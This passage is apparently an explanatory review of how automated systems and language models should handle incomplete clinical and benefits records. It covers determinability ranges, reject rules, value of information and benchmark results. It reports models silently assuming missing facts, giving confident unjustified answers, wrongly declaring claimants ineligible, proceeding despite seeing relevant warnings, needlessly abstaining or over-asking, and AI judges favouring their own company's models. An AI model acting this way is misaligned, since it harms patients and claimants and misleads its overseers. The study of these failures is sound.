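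Overall accuracy rises by nearly eight points, while the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 48. This can happen if the model treats blanks as a sign of good health, which makes it confident and wrong about patients with unrecorded illness. Its correct answers for other patients with sparse records may have lower confidence, so the threshold removes those first.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed, both in theory and with trained models, that letting a model answer only when its confidence is high can widen accuracy gaps between groups. The effect depends on how confidence is distributed among right and wrong answers in each group. A later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), explains that the effect arises when a model relies on spurious correlations, and that a group's accuracy before any confidence threshold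 is applied strongly indicates how large the disparity will be. The 2020 study found that selective prediction can work well if the groups start with equal accuracy. Training the model to reduce the error of its worst-performing group, instead of the average error, can bring the groups closer to equal accuracy.

That remedy has limits when some groups' records contain less than others'. Training can stop a model from treating a missing entry as evidence that nothing is wrong, but it can't supply a diagnosis that nobody wrote down. The clinic can still measure accuracy above the threshold separately for sparse records and, if that accuracy is too low, stop the model from answering in those cases.

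Even a threshold that made the answers equally accurate would treat the groups differently. In the example, the clinic hands over 60% of patients with sparse records to a doctor, and 11% of the others. Patients with sparse records who are handed over may get better care than those the model answered if a doctor sees them the same day, but if they join a queue, they wait longer because their records are incomplete.

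## When is a partial record enough to decide, and when should the system ask or hand over?

When a decision follows a fixed rule, software can check whether the missing facts could change the outcome. If they can't, the decision is determinable, and the system can answer despite the gaps, without relying on a confidence score.

### Working out the range

Many clinical decisions depend on a score, which adds up points for a patient's findings and compares the total with a threshold $T$. If some findings are unknown, software can work out the lowest total the record allows, $S_{\min}$, by giving each unknown item its fewest possible points. It finds the highest, $S_{\max}$, by giving each its most. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, use these two totals to define when a decision is determinable:

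$$
\begin{aligned}
S_{\min} \ge T:\quad & \text{the patient meets the threshold}\\
S_{\max} < T:\quad & \text{the patient does not meet it}\\
S_{\min} < T \le S_{\max}:\quad & \text{the record does not settle the matter}
\end{aligned}
$$

One example is CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Suppose a 68-year-old man's record shows high blood pressure and no heart failure, but doesn't say whether he has diabetes or has ever had a stroke. His total could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so the system can't tell whether he is at high risk and needs to ask.

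The system should ask about a previous stroke first. Either diabetes or a previous stroke would take him to the threshold, but a stroke would do so even if the entry for high blood pressure were wrong. If he has never had a stroke, his range narrows to 1–2, and the system has to ask about diabetes as well.

If the record had shown that he did not have high blood pressure, his score would be between 0 and 3. Diabetes would no longer matter, because he would have at most 1 point without a stroke and at least 2 with one. A form that asked about every blank would ask about diabetes unnecessarily.

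The same check works for other scores. The Apgar score rates newborn babies on five items worth up to 2 points each, and 7 or more is normal. If four items already total 7, the fifth can't change the result. The Glasgow-Imrie score for inflammation of the pancreas has eight items worth a point each, and 3 or more means severe disease. A patient with four normal results and four missing ones could score anything from 0 to 4, so the missing results could change the answer. Watanabe and colleagues found that language models often give a firm answer in cases like this.

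### A missing payslip

Income rules work similarly, except that income has no natural maximum. Suppose a benefit is open to people who earned no more than £2,000 over four weeks, and a claimant's file has three of her four weekly payslips.

If the three payslips total £2,050, she is over the £2,000 limit whatever the fourth one shows, since a week's pay is not normally negative. If they total £1,650, she qualifies only if she earned £350 or less in the missing week, so the office needs either the payslip or evidence of the most she could have earned. A contract for at most 20 hours a week at £15 an hour would be enough, because it caps the missing week at £300 and her total at £1,950.

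Without a cap like that, an incomplete set of payslips can prove that someone earned too much but never that she earned little enough. An office that automates every case it can decide from the records will therefore refuse some people at once while those who may qualify wait. Accepting contracts and employers' letters as evidence of maximum earnings would reduce this imbalance.

The range is also only as reliable as the entries used to calculate it. A total of £2,050 is £50 over the limit, so one misread digit could make an eligible claimant appear ineligible. The office should compare the three figures with the page images before refusing her.

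### An experiment with six calculators

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this approach on six calculators that emergency doctors use. A language model reads the patient's note and labels each input as present, absent or unknown, with the shortest exact quote that supports the label. Code rejects any label whose quote doesn't appear word for word in the note, and treats that input as unknown. This catches invented quotes, but not real quotes that the model has misinterpreted.

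The code then works out every score that the unknown inputs allow. If the scores fall into more than one risk category, it asks the clinician about an input that could change the category, and recalculates after each answer. For example, the HEART score for chest pain puts totals of 0–3 at low risk and 4–6 at moderate risk. Suppose a patient has 2 points on record, and the result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage worth up to 2 points, is missing. The total could be from 2 to 4, so the code asks for the result. If the patient had 0 points on record, the total could not exceed 2, so the code wouldn't ask.

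The main test used 1,200 synthetic cases, 200 for each calculator. Vera Zúñiga left out each input with a probability of 30%, and selected the cases so that the note settled the category in half of them. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, which included traps such as readings from an earlier visit. A simulated clinician answered questions from the true data, but troponin results were not yet available in 10% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, read the notes for every approach except the agent. "Under-triaged" means placed in a lower-risk category than the true one.

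| Approach | Right category | Questions per case | Questions that could not change the category | Answered too early | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for every missing input | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| The same, and confirm doubtful readings | 99.7% | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0% | 40.0% | 8.5% |
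| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Asking only the questions that could matter halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. Treating missing inputs as normal under-triaged about one patient in twelve (95% confidence interval 7.1% to 10.2%).

The agent was a large model that read the note itself, chose its own questions and ran the calculator. With an ideal clinician, it was as accurate as the code, and on untidy notes it did better than the code working from Haiku's readings (99.8% against 98.6%). When the clinician gave no answer to 10% of questions and a wrong answer to 5%, the agent chose the right category in 83.5% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the code. It also answered too early in 2.7% of cases, which the code never did.

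The runs with the unreliable clinician also show that a single accuracy figure can mislead. Treating missing information as normal was 88.0% accurate, slightly above the code. The study counted abstentions as errors, and this method seldom has to abstain because it rarely asks for anything. But it under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the code.

The model that reads the notes can be small. Qwen3.5-9B, running on a laptop, gave 99.8% accuracy. It missed 17% of the findings that the notes recorded as absent, but it labelled them unknown, so the code asked about them. This led to more questions (1.23 per case) rather than wrong answers.

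### Real case reports

Vera Zúñiga also applied the method to 584 published case reports, using a benchmark that supplies the correct scores. The reports contained enough information to settle the category in only 52% of cases:

| Calculator | Used for | Reports that settled the category | Right category if missing counts as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERC | Ruling out a blood clot in the lungs | 90% | 94% |
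| Cockcroft-Gault | Kidney function, for drug doses | 88% | 71% |
| CURB-65 | Severity of pneumonia | 49% | 82% |
| Wells | Likelihood of a blood clot in the lungs | 19% | 81% |
| HEART | Risk in patients with chest pain | 13% | 22% |
| qSOFA | Suspected sepsis | Not tested | Not tested |
| All | | 52% | 69% |

PERC is easy to settle because a patient passes only by meeting all eight criteria, so one abnormal finding is enough to fail. The HEART figure is less certain than it looks, because in a second set of reports, 12 of 20 (60%) were enough to settle the category. The last column is also rough, because the benchmark has known errors. Even with the benchmark's own inputs, the code reproduced only 51% of its Cockcroft-Gault results, since the benchmark sometimes uses a different body weight.

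The 8.5% under-triage figure depends on the synthetic notes being as likely to omit an abnormal finding as a normal one. Real doctors probably record abnormal findings more often, in which case a blank in a real note is better evidence of normality. The harm of treating missing findings as normal also depends on how many are missing. In further simulations, the accuracy of this approach fell from 96.4% with a tenth of the inputs missing to 82.4% with half missing.

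The study has not tested the method with real clinicians or patients, and only one physician, the author, reviewed the calculators. In most of the tests, Claude models both wrote and read the notes, and a small comparison suggests this may have raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The difference in the share of early answers between asking and assuming is much larger, so the main conclusion probably holds even if the exact rates don't.

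### Rules with many branches

Benefit rules often combine conditions instead of adding up points. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) built a system for 82 programmes in New York City. A language model first translates each programme's rules into a short piece of code, which the software runs on an empty record. When the code needs a missing fact, it stops with an error, and a language model turns the name of that fact into a question. The software adds the answer to the record and runs the code again, repeating this process until the code returns a decision.

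With GPT-4o, this approach raised the F1 score for eligibility decisions to 55.6, from 35.7 when the same model was prompted to reason step by step, and asked about the same number of questions. That is still far too low to decide anyone's benefits. One of the researchers did the system's job by hand for 39 decisions and got 89.7% right, though that figure is accuracy, not F1. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may write better programs. An office could also have an expert check each program before using it, which is worth the effort because one error in the code can affect every claim.

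When a file is incomplete, a program that checks conditions in the order they were written can also ask unnecessary questions. Suppose a grant is for people under 25 who have been in foster care, and the file shows that an applicant is 40 but not whether she was in care. If the program checks foster care first, it will stop to ask an intrusive question that can't affect the result. Software that works out all the possible outcomes first would refuse the application without asking.

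### Decisions without a fixed score

Checking every possibility works less well for a prediction model with many inputs, because some extreme value of a missing input could nearly always change the decision. It is more useful to know how likely the decision is to change. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, study a measure of this. Let $e$ be the known facts, $h$ one possible set of values for the missing facts, and $d$ the condition in question, such as a disease. If the system acts when the probability of $d$ is at least $T$, and the known facts already put it there, then

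$$\text{SDP} = \sum_{h} P(h \mid e)\,\big[\,P(d \mid e, h) \ge T\,\big]$$

The square bracket is 1 if the system would still act after learning $h$, and 0 otherwise. The same-decision probability (SDP) is therefore the chance that the decision would stay the same if someone filled in the missing facts. A determinable decision has an SDP of 100%.

The chance that missing information would change a decision is different from the chance that the decision is wrong. Chen and colleagues give an example of software that detects intruders on a computer network from four sensors, two of which it hasn't read yet. It raises the alarm if the probability of an intrusion is at least 50%. In one version of the network, the probability is 77.5%, but there is a 22% chance that the other two readings would cancel the alarm. In another version, the probability is only 59.9%, but no readings from the remaining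 sensors could bring it below 50%. Reading those sensors might be worthwhile in the first version, but it couldn't change the decision in the second, even though the alarm has a 40% chance of being false.

Calculating the SDP exactly is very slow for large models. A hospital can estimate it by drawing several hundred plausible sets of values for the missing entries, running the model on each, and counting how often the decision stays the same. The estimate relies on the same assumptions as imputation, so it can make a decision look more stable than it is.

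### When to hand over

When a record leaves real doubt about a decision, the system has to weigh the risk of an error against the cost of a review. Suppose its answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong decision costs $C_e$, and a review by a person costs $C_r$. Answering then costs $pC_e$ on average. If the reviewer is always right, handing over costs $C_r$. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

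$$pC_e > C_r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a review takes 15 minutes and a wrong decision causes 300 minutes of work and trouble, the system should hand over any case in which it is more than 5% (15/300) likely to be wrong.

The rule is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes-or-no decisions. If giving no answer is treated as 20% as bad as a wrong answer, a system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, no when it is below 20%, and otherwise gives no answer.

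The two possible errors are rarely equally harmful. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which a system declines to answer if the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. Suppose that wrongly refusing a benefit causes a loss of 600 minutes, wrongly paying it causes a loss of 100, and a review takes 15. The system may then pay someone without review if the chance of error is below 15%, but may refuse someone without review only if it is below 2.5%.

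The threshold depends heavily on whose losses the office counts. If it counts only the hour its own staff spend correcting a mistake, the threshold rises to 25%, and many more wrong decisions will go out without review. That calculation leaves out the harm to claimants, who may fall behind on their rent because of a wrong decision.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has, and that organisations usually don't know the error costs either. An office can handle unknown costs by trying a range of them. If the same cases go to review whether an error is counted as 200 minutes or 600, the exact figure doesn't matter. Wrong probabilities are more dangerous, because a system that reports a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 20% will not hand over the case. *Machine Learning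 with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel. A system needs the second reason for a patient unlike anyone in its training data, since its estimate of the risk may be meaningless.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, handing over costs $C_r + \varepsilon C_e$, and the threshold becomes

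$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_e} + \varepsilon$$

If the reviewer errs in 4% of cases, the threshold in the first example rises from 5% to 9%. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised AI assistants, proves an equivalent rule for asking a user who may answer wrongly. The proof assumes that the user's error rate is the same in every case, which is unlikely when records are incomplete. A caseworker who has the same ten payslips as the system, and no time to look for the other two, may be just as likely to be wrong. Handing over helps only if the person can find the missing fact or can judge the file better than the system.

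### What a question is worth

A similar calculation shows whether a question is worth asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard idea from decision theory to language models. Let $V(b)$ be the expected benefit of the best action given current beliefs $b$. If a question $q$ has possible answers $y$, each of which would change the beliefs to $b_y$, and asking costs $c$, the net value of the question is

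$$\text{net value}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

The system asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. It stops when no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fourth payslip would take the claimant whose three payslips total £1,650 over the limit. If any wrong decision loses 300 minutes, paying her without asking loses 90 minutes on average. Seeing the payslip would remove that risk, so the office should ask for it if asking takes 20 minutes. If the chance were only 5%, seeing the payslip would save 15 minutes on average, which is less than the time spent asking.

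When a partial record already settles a decision, no answer can change it, so every further question has a value of zero or less. A question can also have no value while the decision is still open, if the answer that would change the outcome is very unlikely. Software that asks whenever the outcome is open will sometimes ask such questions, but it doesn't need to estimate probabilities, so it can't go wrong by estimating them badly.

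Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The model estimated the probabilities and predicted how the user might answer. Across 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers had to tune for each task and penalty. The new method needs no such tuning because it takes the stakes into account directly, although someone still has to put a number on them.

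It is also possible to value a fact without probabilities. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure how badly the safest plan could turn out if the planner doesn't know whether a fact $h$ is true:

$$\Delta_h = \min_{x}\ \max\{\ell(x;\ \text{without } h),\ \ell(x;\ \text{with } h)\}$$

The loss from plan $x$, written $\ell$, runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that can't be carried out or is extremely costly. In one task, a factory has to choose a blend of ingredients for sweets, and its price list is out of date. The correct price of glucose syrup cuts the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so $\Delta_h$ is 0 and the price isn't worth asking about. The correct price of maltose changes the best blend, and its $\Delta_h$ is 0.093.

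A fact can also be useful only when other facts are known. In a task about planning shared rides, learning of a 25-minute limit on each ride had a value of 0 when the planner knew none of the other missing facts, and 0.141 when it knew all of them. A system that values questions one at a time, as Dong and colleagues' method does, may stop asking too early in such cases.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on claimants to correct an office's best guess. They gave 19 people the missing facts for a set of planning tasks and had them talk to an AI agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies did not state the fact that would have corrected it. The researchers had told participants to answer only specific questions, which may have raised that figure, but a claimant who doesn't know why the office refused her knows even less about what to correct.

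### Urgent decisions and facts nobody can get

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the higher one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change what she does. This range shrinks if waiting for the result harms the patient.

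Stroke treatment shows how this works for individual facts. Clot-dissolving drugs work better the sooner a patient gets them. For eligible patients within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, the American Heart Association's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026) recommends starting as quickly as possible and not waiting for additional advanced scans. But it also calls for measuring blood glucose first, because very high or low glucose can look like a stroke. The reading takes about a minute and could change the decision.

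If nobody can supply a fact, a different fact may be enough. A patient who wakes up with a stroke can't say when it began. The American Heart Association's *Top Take Home Messages for the Emergency Physician* supports giving clot-dissolving drugs to some of these patients if advanced scans show that the treatment is suitable. Whether such scans are essential or a harmful delay may therefore depend on which facts are missing from a patient's records. A benefits office could similarly accept bank statements in place of payslips from an employer that has closed.

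If there is no substitute for the missing information, the system or the person in charge needs a default. Under US vaccination advice, for example, staff treat people with no written record as unvaccinated, because a missed dose leaves them at risk and an extra dose of most vaccines does little harm.

A decision that is easy to reverse needs less information, because a mistake does less harm. An office might pay a claimant provisionally while it looks for her last payslip. This is safer if the office tells her that the payment is provisional and checks her claim within a few weeks, before any overpayment grows too large for her to repay. Refusing her provisionally is harder to undo, because she could be evicted while she waits and a later payment wouldn't reverse that.

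### Is the higher-risk default safe?

Vera Zúñiga recommends assuming the higher-risk category when information is unavailable. In the tests with an unreliable clinician, this put 9.6% to 12.9% of patients in too high a category, which the study calls "the safe direction". That is often true for chest pain in an emergency department, where an unnecessary night under observation is much better than a missed heart attack.

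Intervening as a precaution can do more harm than waiting, because treatment and tests also do harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an illustrative set of harm scores: 95 for a disease that doctors miss, 15 for one that they detect and treat, 5 for an unnecessary intervention and 0 for correctly leaving someone alone. At a risk $p$, the expected harm is $15p + 5(1-p)$ from intervening and $95p$ from waiting. The two are equal at a risk of about 6%. For a patient with a 20% risk, the expected harm is 7 from intervening and 19 from waiting, so intervening is better. At a 3% risk, it is 5.3 from intervening and 2.85 from waiting, so intervening nearly doubles the expected harm, even though a missed disease is scored as 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary intervention.

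Sometimes it isn't clear which assumption is cautious. If a patient's kidney function is unknown, assuming it is poor leads the doctor to lower the dose of many drugs. That protects the patient from an overdose, but too little of an antibiotic may fail to control a serious infection. Assuming that the man with atrial fibrillation has had a stroke would put him at high risk on the CHADS₂ score and might lead the doctor to prescribe a blood thinner, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

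In a benefits office, "higher risk" usually means a higher risk of paying someone who isn't entitled to the money. If the system avoids that risk by default, it refuses claimants whenever a payslip is missing, including some who are eligible. The office may record very few wrong payments and consider the policy cautious, even though it wrongly refuses people who can't afford to lose the money.

Organisations therefore need to choose a default for each decision by comparing how much both errors would harm the patient or claimant, as well as the organisation. They should also record that the result rests on a default, because if a clinic enters an assumed stroke in a man's file as a real one, later checks of the range will not show that anything is missing.

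## Do current language models notice gaps and ask the right questions?

A language model that reads a file often has to notice for itself that a fact is missing. Recent models frequently fail to notice and use a likely value instead. How often this happens depends on their instructions, and the reported rates also depend on how researchers score the responses.

### Scores with missing items

Watanabe and colleagues built ClinDet-Bench to test whether a model can tell when an incomplete record still has enough information to determine the result of a clinical score. It uses 16 scoring systems, including CHADS₂ and the Apgar score. The first version, from February 2026, had 94 cases, and the version published in July has 188. About a third of the records are complete, a third lack items that can't change the result, and a third lack items that could. For each case, the model gives one of three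 answers: the patient meets the criterion, the patient doesn't meet it, or the model can't determine which.

The researchers first asked each model to explain the scoring systems, and counted only the systems it explained correctly. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to mean that the model didn't know the score. These are the shares of right answers in the July version:

| Model | Complete records | Gaps that can't matter | Gaps that could matter | Gaps that could matter, cautious prompt | Gaps that could matter, worked examples |
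|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 9% | 30% | 96% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 39% | 41% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 58% | 58% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 53% | 60% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 83% | 64% | 75% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 91% | 41% | 45% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 74% | 52% | 65% | 90% |

When a missing item could change the result, the models recognised this in only 47% of cases on average. GPT-5.2 did so in 9%, below the 33% expected from choosing among the three answers at random. The models made the opposite error less often, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 got more than a quarter of cases wrong when the record contained enough information to determine the result.

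The cautious prompt warned that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes, and told the model to answer only if it was "super confident". This prompt raised the average for unsettled records from 47% to 55%, but some models became more reluctant in general. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 64% to 75% on unsettled records but fell from 83% to 74% on those with harmless gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 60% to 68% on unsettled records and did not drop on those with harmless gaps.

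Watanabe and colleagues' own results count against their claim that making fewer premature decisions inevitably means withholding more decisions needlessly. In the February version, they reported a significant negative correlation between the two kinds of accuracy (−0.45). With twice as many cases, the correlation was weaker (−0.35) and no longer statistically significant. They also tested a prompt with instructions to work out the lowest and highest possible totals and compare them with the threshold, along with three solved cases from a scoring system outside the benchmark. With this prompt, average accuracy rose to 94% on unsettled records and from 87% to 93% on those with harmless gaps. It fell only on complete records, from 98% to 96%.

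A physician also classified 245 errors that the models made when asked to reason step by step. In 186 of them (76%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item, usually by treating an unmentioned finding as absent. In the February version the figure was 82% (102 of 125). In another 41 errors, the model treated any gap as a reason not to decide, or chose the more severe category as a precaution. Models recognised 32% of unsettled records for scores with more than five items, compared with 59% for shorter scores. Asking a model to check its own answer in a separate session didn't help.

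All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have mostly been tested in other ways. The Claude Opus 5.5 agent described in the previous section rarely answered too early, but it had a calculator for each score, and its instructions let it ask questions.

### Asking for what is missing

Noticing a gap is only useful if the model then responds sensibly. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations. The model received the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could get the rest by questioning a simulated patient. Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never asked questions unless the prompt gave them the option. With that option, they were 11.3% less accurate than when they answered immediately from those initial facts alone.

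Li and colleagues got better results by having the model decide in a separate step whether to ask a question. Before each turn, the model explained what it knew and rated its confidence, in some versions several times. It asked another question unless the rating passed a threshold. Methods of this kind improved accuracy by 22.3%, but it was still 10.3% lower than when the models had all the facts from the start.

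Newer models ask for information when they have to, but they often stop too soon. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds: a first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward, and the planning of long-term treatment. The models could request one piece of information at a time before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%, and the average was 56%.

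In the first two rounds, the models obtained 57% of the available information. In the third they obtained 26%, after an average of 1.8 requests. The third round included the genetic tests on which treatment depends, and several models didn't read them. Models that obtained more information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that requesting more would have helped, because a stronger model may both request more information and have more knowledge. The measure also counts every available item, including tests that a good doctor would skip because they can't affect treatment.

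It was hard to tell from the models' written reasoning what they had left out. Braitsch and colleagues had another AI model grade the reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full, and 91% of the samples passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. A doctor therefore can't assume from a clear, well-argued explanation that the model looked at the test results it needed.

Models can also hand a case over, and they differ greatly in how they use this option. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 200 files, made by showing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence for each of 50 synthetic patients. The models weren't told how much was hidden. They could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand over to a clinician.

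At least two of the three models chose different responses in 137 of the 200 files. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases when it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of it, and in 50% when it had all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra asked for more in only 2% of complete files, and handed cases over more often than Gemini. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models at their defaults.

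Qwen's requests for more information when none was left were not necessarily unreasonable, because even a complete synthetic file can leave a diagnosis in doubt. But nobody could have answered them, so a diagnosis or a handover would have been more useful. An office can prevent some of these requests by telling the model which facts are unobtainable, for example by using the standard code for a question the patient couldn't answer.

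Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked good questions. Whenever it asked and something was still hidden, it chose one item from a list of the hidden facts. The researchers compared the outcome with that of revealing an item at random:

| After one more fact (105 files) | Qwen's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 68% | 57% |
| Gave the right diagnosis | 44% | 38% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were right | 65% | 67% |

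The facts Qwen chose may have made it more willing to give a diagnosis, but there is no clear sign that they made it more accurate. In the 81 files where the chosen and random items differed, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. The test used one fairly small model and one random draw per file, and stronger models may well choose better. But a model in a clinic would have to think of the question itself, which is harder than choosing from a list.

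The extra options also did not make Qwen safer overall. Compared with a version that could only answer or abstain, the version with the extra options corrected or handed over 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 right ones. The overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed.

### Outside medicine

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary detail. For example, one question about a dog's dose of a drug in milligrams per kilogram doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers counted a response as abstention if it refused to answer, pointed out the problem or asked for clarification.

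Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in reasoning did 24% worse on average than the models they were built from, and often made up the missing details. The models in the study are now old, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests newer models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. In some tasks, the agent should hold back because of something it can discover only while working. Claude Opus 4.7 held back in 79% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 68% and Kimi K2.5 in 49%. The older GPT-5 held back in 73%, so newer models are not always more careful. When GPT-5.5 failed, it had usually seen the relevant information and gone ahead anyway, which happened in 28% of runs. It never looked at the information in only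 3%.

The closest test to the work of a benefits office comes from Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*. They worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefit, and withheld between one and four essential facts in 56% of them. Every system could consult the law and the state's official guidance. With a simple prompt, the four systems recognised on average only 15% of the cases that nobody could properly decide. A more detailed prompt told three of the models to answer "inconclusive" and list the missing facts if anything critical was absent:

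| System | Complete, simple prompt | Incomplete, simple prompt | Complete, detailed prompt | Incomplete, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Cases that lacked a single fact were the hardest to recognise as incomplete. Sonnet and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents, recognised 7% of them. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the cases that lacked four facts.

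The simple prompt asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a case might be impossible to decide, which probably made the results worse. But a busy office could easily write such a prompt. The detailed prompt helped every model with incomplete cases, though GPT-5.2 then also declined to decide many cases it could have decided.

Real claims are messier than these. Afane and colleagues note that people give vague statements and conflicting accounts, and may disagree about which facts are legally relevant. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that most tests of legal AI avoid this difficulty because legal experts have already selected and ordered the relevant facts. A person without a lawyer may omit a decisive fact because she doesn't know it matters. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which models silently assumed the omitted facts 41% of the time.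 A high score on a law exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a form a claimant filled in herself.

### How the test affects the result

Some tests reward a model for abstaining whenever anything is missing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes 100 questions for which abstaining is always correct. GPT-4o abstained on none of them without instructions and on all 100 when told to abstain if it lacked evidence. But a program that refused every question would also abstain on all 100. A useful test also needs cases with harmless gaps, as in ClinDet-Bench, so that needless abstention counts as an error.

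Scoring only answers and abstentions misses responses that combine the two. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) points out that a partial answer may be useful if the system clearly states what evidence is missing. A test that rewards only abstention would mark such an answer as a failure, while one that rewards only answer quality would encourage models not to mention what is missing.

The format of a question also affects whether a model reports missing data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests models on scientific questions after removing the data needed to answer them. When the researchers added "the provided data are insufficient" to the list of answers, Claude Opus 5.5 chose it for 59% of these questions, and never when the data were intact. It still gave the original answer to 37% of the questions, down from 85% without the added option. A doctor's request to summarise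 a file comes with no such list, so multiple-choice tests that offer the option probably make models look more careful than they are in normal use.

Open-ended responses avoid that problem, but someone has to judge them. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and had four models reply. Four AI judges then decided whether each reply acknowledged the missing information or gave a confident answer as though nothing were missing. This table shows how often they found unjustified confidence:

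| Model | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by the three models from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it was the only judge, but its rate doubled and it fell to third when other companies' models judged it. This is partly because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab still found that judges tended to favour models from their own company, though the effect for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance.

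Human judges were generally stricter than the AI judges. On a sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The clinicians disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the replies. The stricter clinician approved only 74% of the replies that all four AI judges approved.

Deleting half a message doesn't always make it unanswerable. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened conversations behind the sample and judged that 14 could still be answered. Seven asked for help with rewriting or administration, where a confident reply may be fine. Compared with the human raters, the AI judges were more lenient in the clinical cases that did lack essential facts than they were overall. Afrasyab did this check alone and was also one of the three human raters, so the exact figures need confirmation.

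Comparisons with experts can be uncertain as well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are far worse than experts at abstaining on questions with images. But it estimated expert performance largely from published exam scores and didn't test any experts on the task. An office that wants to know how a model handles its own files would do better to have two caseworkers independently mark a sample of the model's replies, including some to files with harmless gaps.

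### Why models fill gaps

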